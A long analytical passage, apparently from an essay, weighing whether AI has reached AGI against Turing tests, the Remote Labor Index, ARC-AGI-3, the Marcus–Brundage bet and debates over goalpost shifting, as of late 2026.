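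The interrogators were psychology undergraduates and paid online participants, and most of them made small talk. Only 12% asked the kind of questions Turing had expected, about knowledge or reasoning. The few interrogators who typed something strange or used well-known tricks for overriding a chatbot's instructions were the most accurate.

GPT-4.5 performed this well only when instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. With little instruction beyond passing as human, it won 36% of the time. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23% of the time, sometimes because interrogators thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

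Jones and Bergen then repeated the test with 15-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5, which won 59% of the time. The lower figure could come from the extra time or the change of model, but the interrogators still did no better than chance. Models have therefore met the criterion of a short Turing test with ordinary judges.

Kurzweil's bet with Kapor sets a much harder test, and *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) describes its rules in detail. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must at least match those of two of the three people.

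A computer that the judges could not tell from the people at all would still have only about an even chance of ranking in the top two, or slightly better because ties count in its favour. But Kurzweil can call for more than one attempt before the end of 2029 if he raises the money.

Nobody seems to have published a trial on these terms. Jones and Bergen suggest trying conversations of an hour or more, expert judges, rewards for accuracy and practice with feedback, any of which might help interrogators identify the machine. Their evidence on whether more time helps is mixed. In the five-minute study, verdicts were more accurate in longer games with Meta's Llama model, but tripling the time limit did not raise interrogators' accuracy above chance.

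In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 comparisons across six tasks, including conversation, image captioning and colour estimation. They found that the gap is narrowing but has not closed. The Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) at one point showed an estimate of May 2029.

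The short test turned out to be a poor proxy for general ability, as LeCun had expected. GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025, and that October the best AI agent matched professionals on only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test may measure how humanlike a machine seems rather than how intelligent it is. Bostrom claimed that only a general AI could pass a test in which experts questioned it for about an hour, so the short test's results don't refute his claim.

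### Paid work

Nilsson's employment test requires machines to be able to do about 80% of human jobs, and Müller and Bostrom's definition requires them to be able to do most professions. No one has tested AI on a representative range of jobs or professions. The closest test is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in an October 2025 paper of that name. It measures how often AI agents produce work at least as good as a human professional's on freelance projects that clients had paid for.

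The best agent in that first paper scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A score of 41.3% may be closer to human performance than it looks. If two equally good freelancers did the same project, each would match or beat the other at least half the time. So a typical professional might score not much more than 50%, or even less if the freelancers in the index were unusually good. The score also doesn't measure how bad the other 59% of the results were. A slightly worse logo, which a client might still use, and a file that won't open both count as failures.

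Even a score well above 50% would not show that AI could do the work of most professions. A freelance project comes with a brief and a clear end product, because somebody has already found the client and worked out what they need. An architect also has to visit the site, negotiate with planners, notice when the client has asked for the wrong thing and remain responsible for the building years later.

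The average also doesn't show how the successes are distributed across fields. An AI could score 41% by completing nearly all the projects in some fields and almost none in others, and it might then be close to mastering a few professions. It could also score 41% by completing about two-fifths of the projects in every field, without mastering any profession.

Employers would also care how much supervision the work needed. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model succeeded, but Halperin had to watch over it for three hours.

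Remote projects also leave out nursing, plumbing, cooking and all other jobs that must be done in person. Current models meet neither Nilsson's criterion nor Müller and Bostrom's. They also fall short of the 2019 survey's threshold of 90% of economically relevant tasks, since physical tasks surely make up more than a tenth of the total. The lowest threshold in the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, half of the tasks that people do for pay, is harder to judge. AI may be close to it or well short of it, and finding out would require a representative sample of all paid tasks.

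### Physical work

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot and set them ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. The ability of language models to control a body at all is a big step towards meeting the older definitions, most of which included physical work.

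But dropping a glass in a simulation causes no damage or injuries. A 39% failure rate would also be too high for most manual jobs. Brooks's 2018 example was assembling IKEA furniture, and success at ten simulated tasks is weak evidence that AI can do that. On balance, AI has partly met the criterion for simple physical tasks but has not met Brooks's standard of human dexterity.

### Every task, and any goal

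Machines don't meet a definition that covers every task if they clearly fail at even one. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects, so machines don't yet meet the definition of HLMI that Grace and colleagues used, which requires them to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They are even further from meeting Tegmark's "any goal" criterion.

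A single failure is enough to show that machines don't meet a definition that covers every task. Confirming that they do meet it is much harder, because nobody can check every task and people will go on looking for exceptions. A single failure doesn't settle whether machines meet a definition that covers "most professions". Near that threshold, even a confident "no" requires counting professions, which nobody has done.

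Transformative AI means AI that brings about a change as large as the industrial revolution. That has not happened, and investors do not seem to expect it soon. Halperin told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add roughly a point to real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but expected growth of 10% or more would put them near 10%. Halperin also cites a paper by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields have on average fallen around major model releases.

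### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said he thought that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold". His prediction is about what people will call AGI, so it could come true without a model reaching any particular ability.

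Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Roytburg counts this as Huang's third such claim. In March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but his September post didn't mention that test. The financial analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that it was still hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an AI agent alone, had built such a business. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that on the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

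Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. A financial incentive is a reason to discount Huang's opinion, but it isn't evidence of what Astra can or can't do.

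Toby Walsh, who ran the 2017 survey of AI and robotics experts, told the Australian publication Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but he was asking whether Astra matched *all* human cognitive abilities. A machine could fail at something trivial and still do the work of most professions.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, does not believe that Astra is AGI, but for a different reason. She thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Johnson argued that what counts as "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI's other phrase, "generally smarter than humans", does not specify which humans, or smarter at what.

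If no definition is good enough, however, nobody can say that Astra isn't AGI either. It is more useful to check Astra against one definition. OpenAI's own 2018 charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and Astra did not meet that definition on the Remote Labor Index, the best available measure of paid work. The charter's wording leaves borderline cases unclear, but Astra's score of 21% is far too low to meet it, even if a typical professional would score only 50%. The figure comes from Anthropic, a competitor, but Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 did no better.

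The AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, responded to both executives a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed, none of which it considers generally accepted. Besides Turing's and Nilsson's, they include the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain from its design. For both the Turing and Lovelace tests, the comparison had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models, and no one had given Astra the Turing Test, the field's oldest, when people began declaring it AGI.

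Older definitions also differ on whether a single system must have all the required abilities. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that month. According to the company, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society also lists Waymo's research comparing the crash rates of its driverless cars with those of human drivers. These results do not count towards a claim about Astra or towards definitions that require a single system, such as the one in the Metaculus questions. They could count towards HLMI in the 2016 sense, which refers to "machines" in the plural.

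Some definitions of AGI are so undemanding that models met them years before Astra. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser quotes the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived when machines "started to have language". Agüera y Arcas treats generality and skill as separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman at one thing, while the first large language models did a very wide range of things badly. The book that Legg named in 2001 defines AGI similarly but also requires self-understanding and self-control, which are harder to check.

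Other early advocates of AGI disagree. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet, and Ben Goertzel found that Astra was faster than him but did nothing he couldn't do himself. AGI had been around for years under the broadest definitions but had not arrived under the work-based ones. It is hard to name a definition from 2014–2020 that Astra clearly met but the models just before it did not.

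### ARC-AGI-3

The best evidence that Astra was something new came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, one for each kind of harness (the software that connects a model to the games) used in the test.

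With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes as it plays. With the other, OpenAI's software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. The gap in Astra's scores seems to come mainly from this difference in memory. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but were at least 96.7% at every effort setting when its reasoning was preserved, even with reasoning effort set to "none".

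The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the one the benchmark supports, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. The standard harness is also fairer for comparing models from different companies. But the higher score may be fairer for comparing models with people, because the roughly 500 members of the public who set the human baseline kept their train of thought between moves.

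With its reasoning preserved, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure.

Astra did better than people but cost more. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. At that rate, $18,817 would have paid for about 1,470 attempts. Playing these games isn't anyone's job, but the example shows how a machine could do better than people without being cheaper, and the 2016 HLMI definition requires both.

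ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it did not claim that Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Later results support this caution. ARC Prize's *Results* lists models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97% by November 2026. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 97.7% on the games but 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index in the same month.

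### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Marcus prefers a list of ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In December 2024, they agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that doing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't.

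Ordinary adults might do four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning an unfamiliar video game within hours. Two need expert skill, such as writing a legal brief without inventing any cases. The last four are at the limit of what people can do, and include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. The bet excludes physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that its outcome would not depend on progress in hardware.

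A machine that did all of the first six tasks would still need to do two of the last four. Hardly any human could pass, so although this test covers no physical work, it sets a much higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's typical human. Forrester similarly objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" definition of Hendrycks and colleagues concrete, but few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, and the list is older than that definition.

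A panel of judges will decide the bet, so there is no official score yet. An anonymous online summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*, reports that Marcus thinks Astra meets one or two of the criteria, but an anonymous summary is weak evidence even of his opinion.

There is some evidence on three of the tasks. Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models can learn new games quickly, though its puzzles are much simpler than a commercial video game. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is a good sign for the task of converting written proofs into a form computers can check, but the amended rules require success on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The Navier–Stokes solution is a strong candidate for the discovery task. A different model found it, but this may not matter because the bet allows some tailoring of systems to tasks. Even if the judges accepted all three,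 AI would still need to complete five more tasks.

### Which forecasts people can now score

Most of the median dates forecast in 2014–2020 are still in the future, so nobody can yet call them right or wrong. But we can already ask whether people would agree that the event had happened.

| Criterion | Late 2026 | Could people agree on a score? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test of 5–15 minutes with ordinary judges | Met | Yes |
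| Turing test under Kurzweil's rules | Untested | Yes, by the end of 2029 |
| Half of paid tasks (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Untested | Yes, if someone tests a fair sample |
| Most professions (Müller and Bostrom) or 80% of jobs (Nilsson) | Not met | For now, but less easily near the threshold |
| Every task, better and more cheaply (Grace and colleagues) | Not met | Easy to rule out, hard to confirm |
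| Any goal (Tegmark) | Not met | Easy to rule out, hard to confirm |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not met | For now, but it doesn't say which humans |
| Transformative AI | Not met | Yes, if the definition gives a rate of growth |
| Human dexterity, memory, long-term goals and awareness (Brooks) | Not met | Dexterity yes, awareness no |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Not met | Only in clear cases, since nobody has listed the domains |

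Respondents to the 2012–13 and 2016 surveys gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by years that have now passed, and it has not arrived. They thought this was the most likely outcome, so it is only weak evidence that their forecasts were accurate.

Forecasts of narrow events are the easiest to score because they are specific. Bostrom's date for Go was too late, and so were many of the 2016 survey's dates for particular tasks. Other forecasts were too early, such as Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed.

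The name "Turing test" covers tests of very different difficulty. In 2009, AGI conference participants gave AI a 50% chance of passing it by 2040. That date was well over a decade too late if they meant five minutes with a student, but it could still be about right if they meant two hours with experts.

Other forecasts are too vague for more evidence to help. Nobody can score the anonymous guesses in Ford's poll without knowing what each respondent had in mind. If someone claims in 2028 that Legg's "roughly human level AGI" has arrived, a critic who reads the phrase more strictly could deny it, and the 2009 wording doesn't determine which reading is correct.

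*2025 in AI predictions* grades two more recent predictions that show how much the wording matters. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human" by the end of 2025. The verdict was "mostly false", with the caveat that AI's uneven abilities made the prediction hard to judge. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet that AGI would exist by the same date, defining it as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as Taelin. That is a strange definition of general intelligence, but the verdict was "false", with no such caveat.

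## When it is reasonable to drop a criterion that machines have met

When GPT-4.5 passed a short Turing test in 2025, few people concluded that human-level AI had arrived. AI researchers have complained about such reactions for decades, saying that critics treat an ability as a sign of intelligence until a machine has it, then decide that it never required intelligence. Pamela McCorduck described this pattern, known as the AI effect, in *Machines Who Think*, a history of the field. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet."

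Hofstadter also speculated in the same book that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching about 200 million positions a second, but it couldn't talk about poetry or any other subject. People were right to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence, because keeping the test would have meant calling Deep Blue generally intelligent.

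The criteria for calling something "AI" have also loosened. According to *Turing cycles* (2026), a post on a philosophy blog, people did not call neural networks AI in the 1990s, but marketers now apply the word to all sorts of machine learning.

### Replacing a proxy and raising a target

People used chess as a proxy for general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that it was a poor proxy, but general intelligence was still the target.

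Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, defends some goalpost shifting on similar grounds. Patel, if shown Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. By late 2025, models had general understanding and could reason and learn from a few examples, which Patel had expected to be enough for AGI, but they could not do that work. Patel concluded that intelligence and labour involve more than those abilities. Patel's target was to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely, and CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI definition* quotes Patel using nearly the same figure in a podcast. This is closer to replacing a proxy than to correcting a definition that was too narrow, which is how Patel describes it.

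Patel's main evidence that models fall short is revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude lower. The gap was closer to three orders of magnitude, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined annualised revenue of about $30 billion at the end of 2025. Revenue is also only a proxy for capability, because competition or slow adoption could keep it low even if models could do the work. Patel rejects slow adoption as an explanation, arguing that firms hire people all the time and that an AI as capable as a person should be easier to take on, since it could read a company's files in minutes.

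The meaning of "general" is a better example of a raised target. Researchers adopted the term AGI in the early 2000s to distinguish their goal from narrow systems, such as those that detect credit card fraud. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski argues that GPT-4 is AGI because it is plainly not narrow, and that anyone in the field who denies this is moving the goalposts. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd accepts that any threshold on a continuous scale is arbitrary but prefers the human level. He thinks an AI with a narrower range of abilities than people remains a tool, while one that can do almost everything people can would be more like an addition to the workforce.

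That is a good reason for someone interested in economic change to choose the higher target, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 failed the lower one. Someone who used AGI to mean "not narrow" in 2007 and required parity with skilled professionals in 2023 has raised the target, even if the new one is sensible. Demski's charge does not apply to people who always used AGI to mean human-level AI, as Gubrud did in 1997.

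Whether the dropped criterion was a sign of AGI or the target itself affects how to score old forecasts. If someone expected AGI by 2030 and used chess as a sign of it, Deep Blue's win settles their forecast about chess but not their forecast about AGI. If machines met the target itself and the forecaster then raises it, the old forecast should count as having come true, and the forecaster needs to give a new date for the new target.

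### The argument that AGI has already arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current language models are AGI by reasonable standards. They think people who disagree often demand more of machines than of other people. They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

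Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence. Some philosophers deny this, but Chen and colleagues set that view aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, but think it is enough to work with clear cases, such as people, who have it, and pocket calculators, which do not.

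*Turing cycles* objects that human-level intelligence consists of many related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. This is a serious problem for reasoning from clear cases. A person has nearly all of these abilities and a calculator has almost none, so neither shows how to classify a model that has an unusual mix of them.

Chen and colleagues then argue that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike design or superintelligence. No person knows everything. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they also point out that an octopus can control its eight arms independently, which no human can do. They excuse models' false statements on the grounds that people have false memories and biases too.

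The best objection to this step is that models fail at things almost everyone can do. Todd's examples in early 2026 included organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, finding one's way around a website and dealing with a scammer while running a vending machine. Chen and colleagues' reply is convincing for specialised skills such as number theory, which nobody expects a good lawyer to know, but less so for ordinary ones. Models have improved since Todd wrote, but the best of them still falls short of a professional's standard on most Remote Labor Index projects.

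A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) thinks the comparison favours machines in another way. Chen and colleagues don't expect a model to match specialists in every field, because no person could, but models have far more data, memory and energy than any person. The commenter likens this to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing it with a bird and announcing that we have achieved flight. This is a good objection to calling models efficient, but it matters less to an employer, who needs the work done and can compare the costs.

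Chen and colleagues also dismiss the requirement that an intelligent system have a body as a human-centred bias. They point out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, finds this inconsistent with a definition of general intelligence based on what humans can do. If controlling a body counts as a cognitive task, a system without a body lacks an ability that the definition seems to require.

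#### Behaviour and mechanism

Their next premise is that people judge each other's intelligence by behaviour. We don't look inside someone's head before deciding that they understand a conversation, so Chen and colleagues see no reason to require this for machines.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, replies that the two cases differ because engineers built language models and know how they operate. On this view, statistical prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) is enough to explain what the models do, without adding intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a related point on Daily Nous. He imagines a machine that looks up its answers in a table large enough to handle any typed conversation, and argues that nobody would call it intelligent. The table would be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin considers this irrelevant because the example only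 has to show that good answers are possible without intelligence.

Johnson quotes Leon Bergen, one of the Nature article's four authors, as replying that "we do not understand why we were successful". Engineers know how they trained the models, but they lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Vannacci acknowledges that the models' complexity makes individual outputs hard to trace, but considers the general principle a sufficient explanation. By the same reasoning, a complete theory of the brain would make it unnecessary to call people intelligent. Vannacci could answer that the concept of intelligence comes from people, but that would mean a machine whose mechanism fully explained its behaviour could never qualify as intelligent, whatever it did.

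*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus) gives more practical evidence. When people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdicts for different reasons. When the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models tended to answer confidently. This is a stronger objection than the look-up table argument because it identifies a difference that would matter at work. Because the evidence is behavioural, it supports testing models more widely rather than abandoning behavioural tests.

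Most timelines don't depend on this dispute. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI by what a machine can do, so even Maudlin's table would qualify if it could carry out most human professions.

#### Three tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues divide the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They argue that models have passed the first two, which is more than we ask of people.

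The evidence for the highest tier has become much stronger since then. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted AI's solutions to some of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems were obscure and partly because the models had recombined existing techniques. In September 2026, OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which was one of the most famous in mathematics and had not stayed open for lack of expert interest.

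A more persistent objection is that models are poor at learning over time. Patel describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel thinks this misses what makes people valuable, which is that they learn from feedback on the job and apply it to the next task, without needing a new training programme for every small task in every laboratory.

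Chen and colleagues reply to a similar complaint, that models need far more examples than children do, by saying that a chess master who trained for ten years is as good as one who needed only a year. This answers the complaint about slow learning but not Patel's, because both masters kept what they learned, whereas a model may have to be retrained before it can reliably keep a new skill.

David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compares models' weaknesses with neurological disorders such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and doubts that such deficits rule out general intelligence. That seems right, but a person who couldn't form new memories would struggle in most professions. So models could have general intelligence, as Chen and colleagues claim, and still be well short of HLMI. Chen and colleagues also say that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, since the Oracle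 of Delphi answered only when asked. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", so a system could be AGI in Chen and colleagues' sense without meeting the charter's definition.

### Whether Marcus has moved his own goalposts

Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* argues that Marcus drew the wrong lesson from models' mistakes. Marcus had found questions that GPT-2 got wrong. The larger GPT-3 did significantly better, but he found different questions that it got wrong and remained just as sceptical of the approach.

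In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus says that many people's goalposts may have moved but "mine have not". He defines AGI as flexible, general intelligence that is at least as resourceful and reliable as a human's. He dates this definition to May 2023, but he had used the same words in 2022, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*.

Marcus's tests have changed more. In the 2022 letter, he offered Musk a bet on five tasks: following a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and translating mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check. Musk would win if AI could do any three in 2029. In June 2024, Marcus added that a single system had to do all three. That December, his bet with Brundage required eight out of ten tasks.

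The newer list keeps four of the original five tasks and leaves out cooking. Under the 2022 terms, a system that could follow films, understand novels and write the code would have passed. Under the 2024 terms, it would need five more tasks, and at least one of the eight would have to be a prize-worthy book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. The newer test is much harder in practice, although a system could pass it and still fail the older one. If it failed at both films and novels and couldn't cook, it would have completed only two of the original tasks, one fewer than the 2022 terms required.

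In Marcus's defence, he and Brundage drew the ten tasks from two separate lists, one for AGI and one for intelligence on a par with leading humans, and they described success on eight as strong evidence of generality rather than the minimum for it. They also later made the mathematics task easier by limiting it to proofs that rely mainly on results already in formal libraries. So Marcus's definition has not changed, but the test he was willing to bet on has become harder overall.

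The standard can also shift in use, because the definition doesn't say how to measure reliability. If a model invents a legal case in one brief out of a thousand, people could disagree about whether it is as reliable as a lawyer. Marcus can keep finding new failures without contradicting himself, while his critics say that he will never be satisfied. The bet with Brundage partly solves this problem, since a panel of judges will decide the result.

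Marcus also accuses others of lowering the standard. One of his examples is Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig compared language models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by today's standards but already general-purpose. Marcus replied that models still could not reliably write a biography without making things up. The two sides disagree about whether generality requires reliability or whether reliability can come later, and both can find support in an early definition of AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 2007 definition by Legg and Marcus Hutter based on achieving goals in a wide range of environments. The book that Legg named in 2001 used a much less demanding definition.

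### A drive to the Bay Area

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to the destination of a drive to the Bay Area. For someone setting out from Chicago, "the Bay Area" is clear enough, because the road is the same whether they want San Francisco, Oakland or San Jose. As they get close, they have to choose. Passengers who agreed for most of the trip may now disagree about whether they have arrived, even though the name still means the same thing and nobody has moved the destination.

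The AI policy researcher Helen Toner similarly describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" that looks like a single point from a distance. She thinks today's systems are inside the cloud, because they meet some people's definitions but not others', and that the term had stopped being useful as early as 2022. She recommends naming particular milestones instead, such as fully automated AI research. "Superintelligence" is just as vague, but she thinks it is still far enough from current systems to be a useful direction.

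The comparison explains why people who once seemed to agree can sincerely accuse each other of moving the goalposts. But it assumes that the possible destinations are close together, much as forecasters used to assume that abilities would arrive together. The 2016 survey suggests that the destinations were never close. Its respondents put HLMI 45 years away and full automation of labor 122 years away, a gap of 77 years, so for them the definition mattered from the beginning.

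Aguilera Briones offers a different explanation, based on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of essentially contested concepts. These are terms from areas such as politics, art and morality that competent people never stop disputing, because applying them involves a value judgement as well as a description. Aguilera Briones thinks AGI has several of the features Gallie described, but leaves open whether it has all of them. One of Gallie's conditions is that the rival sides recognise a shared example. Human beings could plausibly be that example, since both Chen and colleagues and Vannacci start from human intelligence.

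If AGI is a contested concept, better evidence about what machines can do won't end the argument. Aguilera Briones points to the 2023 dispute over whether an early version of GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. People largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about machines that can do every job better and more cheaply than people. In Irving's comparison, the car would by then have visited every town in the Bay Area, so everyone should agree that it had arrived. If the concept is essentially contested, some people would still disagree. Maudlin, for example, was asked on Daily Nous whether any performance could persuade him that a system very unlike a human was intelligent, and he answered that output alone could not. Irving's comparison therefore seems better suited to definitions based on work, and Gallie's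 idea to arguments about whether machines are "really" intelligent.

### A test for a fair revision

Three questions help distinguish a fair revision from an excuse. Did the person state the new standard before machines met the old one? Does the new standard follow from the purpose of the old one? Would the person accept a machine's success on the new standard?

| Revision | Stated beforehand? | Follows from the original purpose? | Would its author accept success? |
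|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's rejection of the Turing test (2018) | Yes | Yes, he thought it too easy to trick | Unclear, since he expected further obstacles |
| Marcus's single-system rule (2024) | Yes | Yes, since the bet was about generality | Yes, under the terms of the bet |
| Patel's requirement for learning on the job (2025) | No | Yes, the target is still knowledge work | Only if it leads to automating the work |
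| Vannacci's condition about mechanism (2026) | No | Only if the purpose was to explain behaviour | Yes, but performance alone could not meet it |

It can still be reasonable to drop a criterion when the answer to the first question is "no". Nobody in 1979 could be sure how a computer would win at chess, and people learn what is wrong with a test partly by watching machines pass it. But a reason thought of afterwards deserves more suspicion. ARC Prize avoided this problem by stating the limits of ARC-AGI-3 when it launched the benchmark. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* similarly describes the earlier ARC-AGI-2 as a low bar meant to guide research, so there is already a reason not to call a model AGI when it passes.

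Patel answers the third question frankly, expecting significant progress on learning from experience by 2030 and expecting to say then that AGI needs something else. This would look like an excuse if learning from experience were the target. It is acceptable because Patel has also defined success as automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs, which other people can check.

The same questions apply to people who lower a standard. When Huang announced that AGI had arrived, he did not explain why his earlier test, creating a $1 billion company, no longer mattered.
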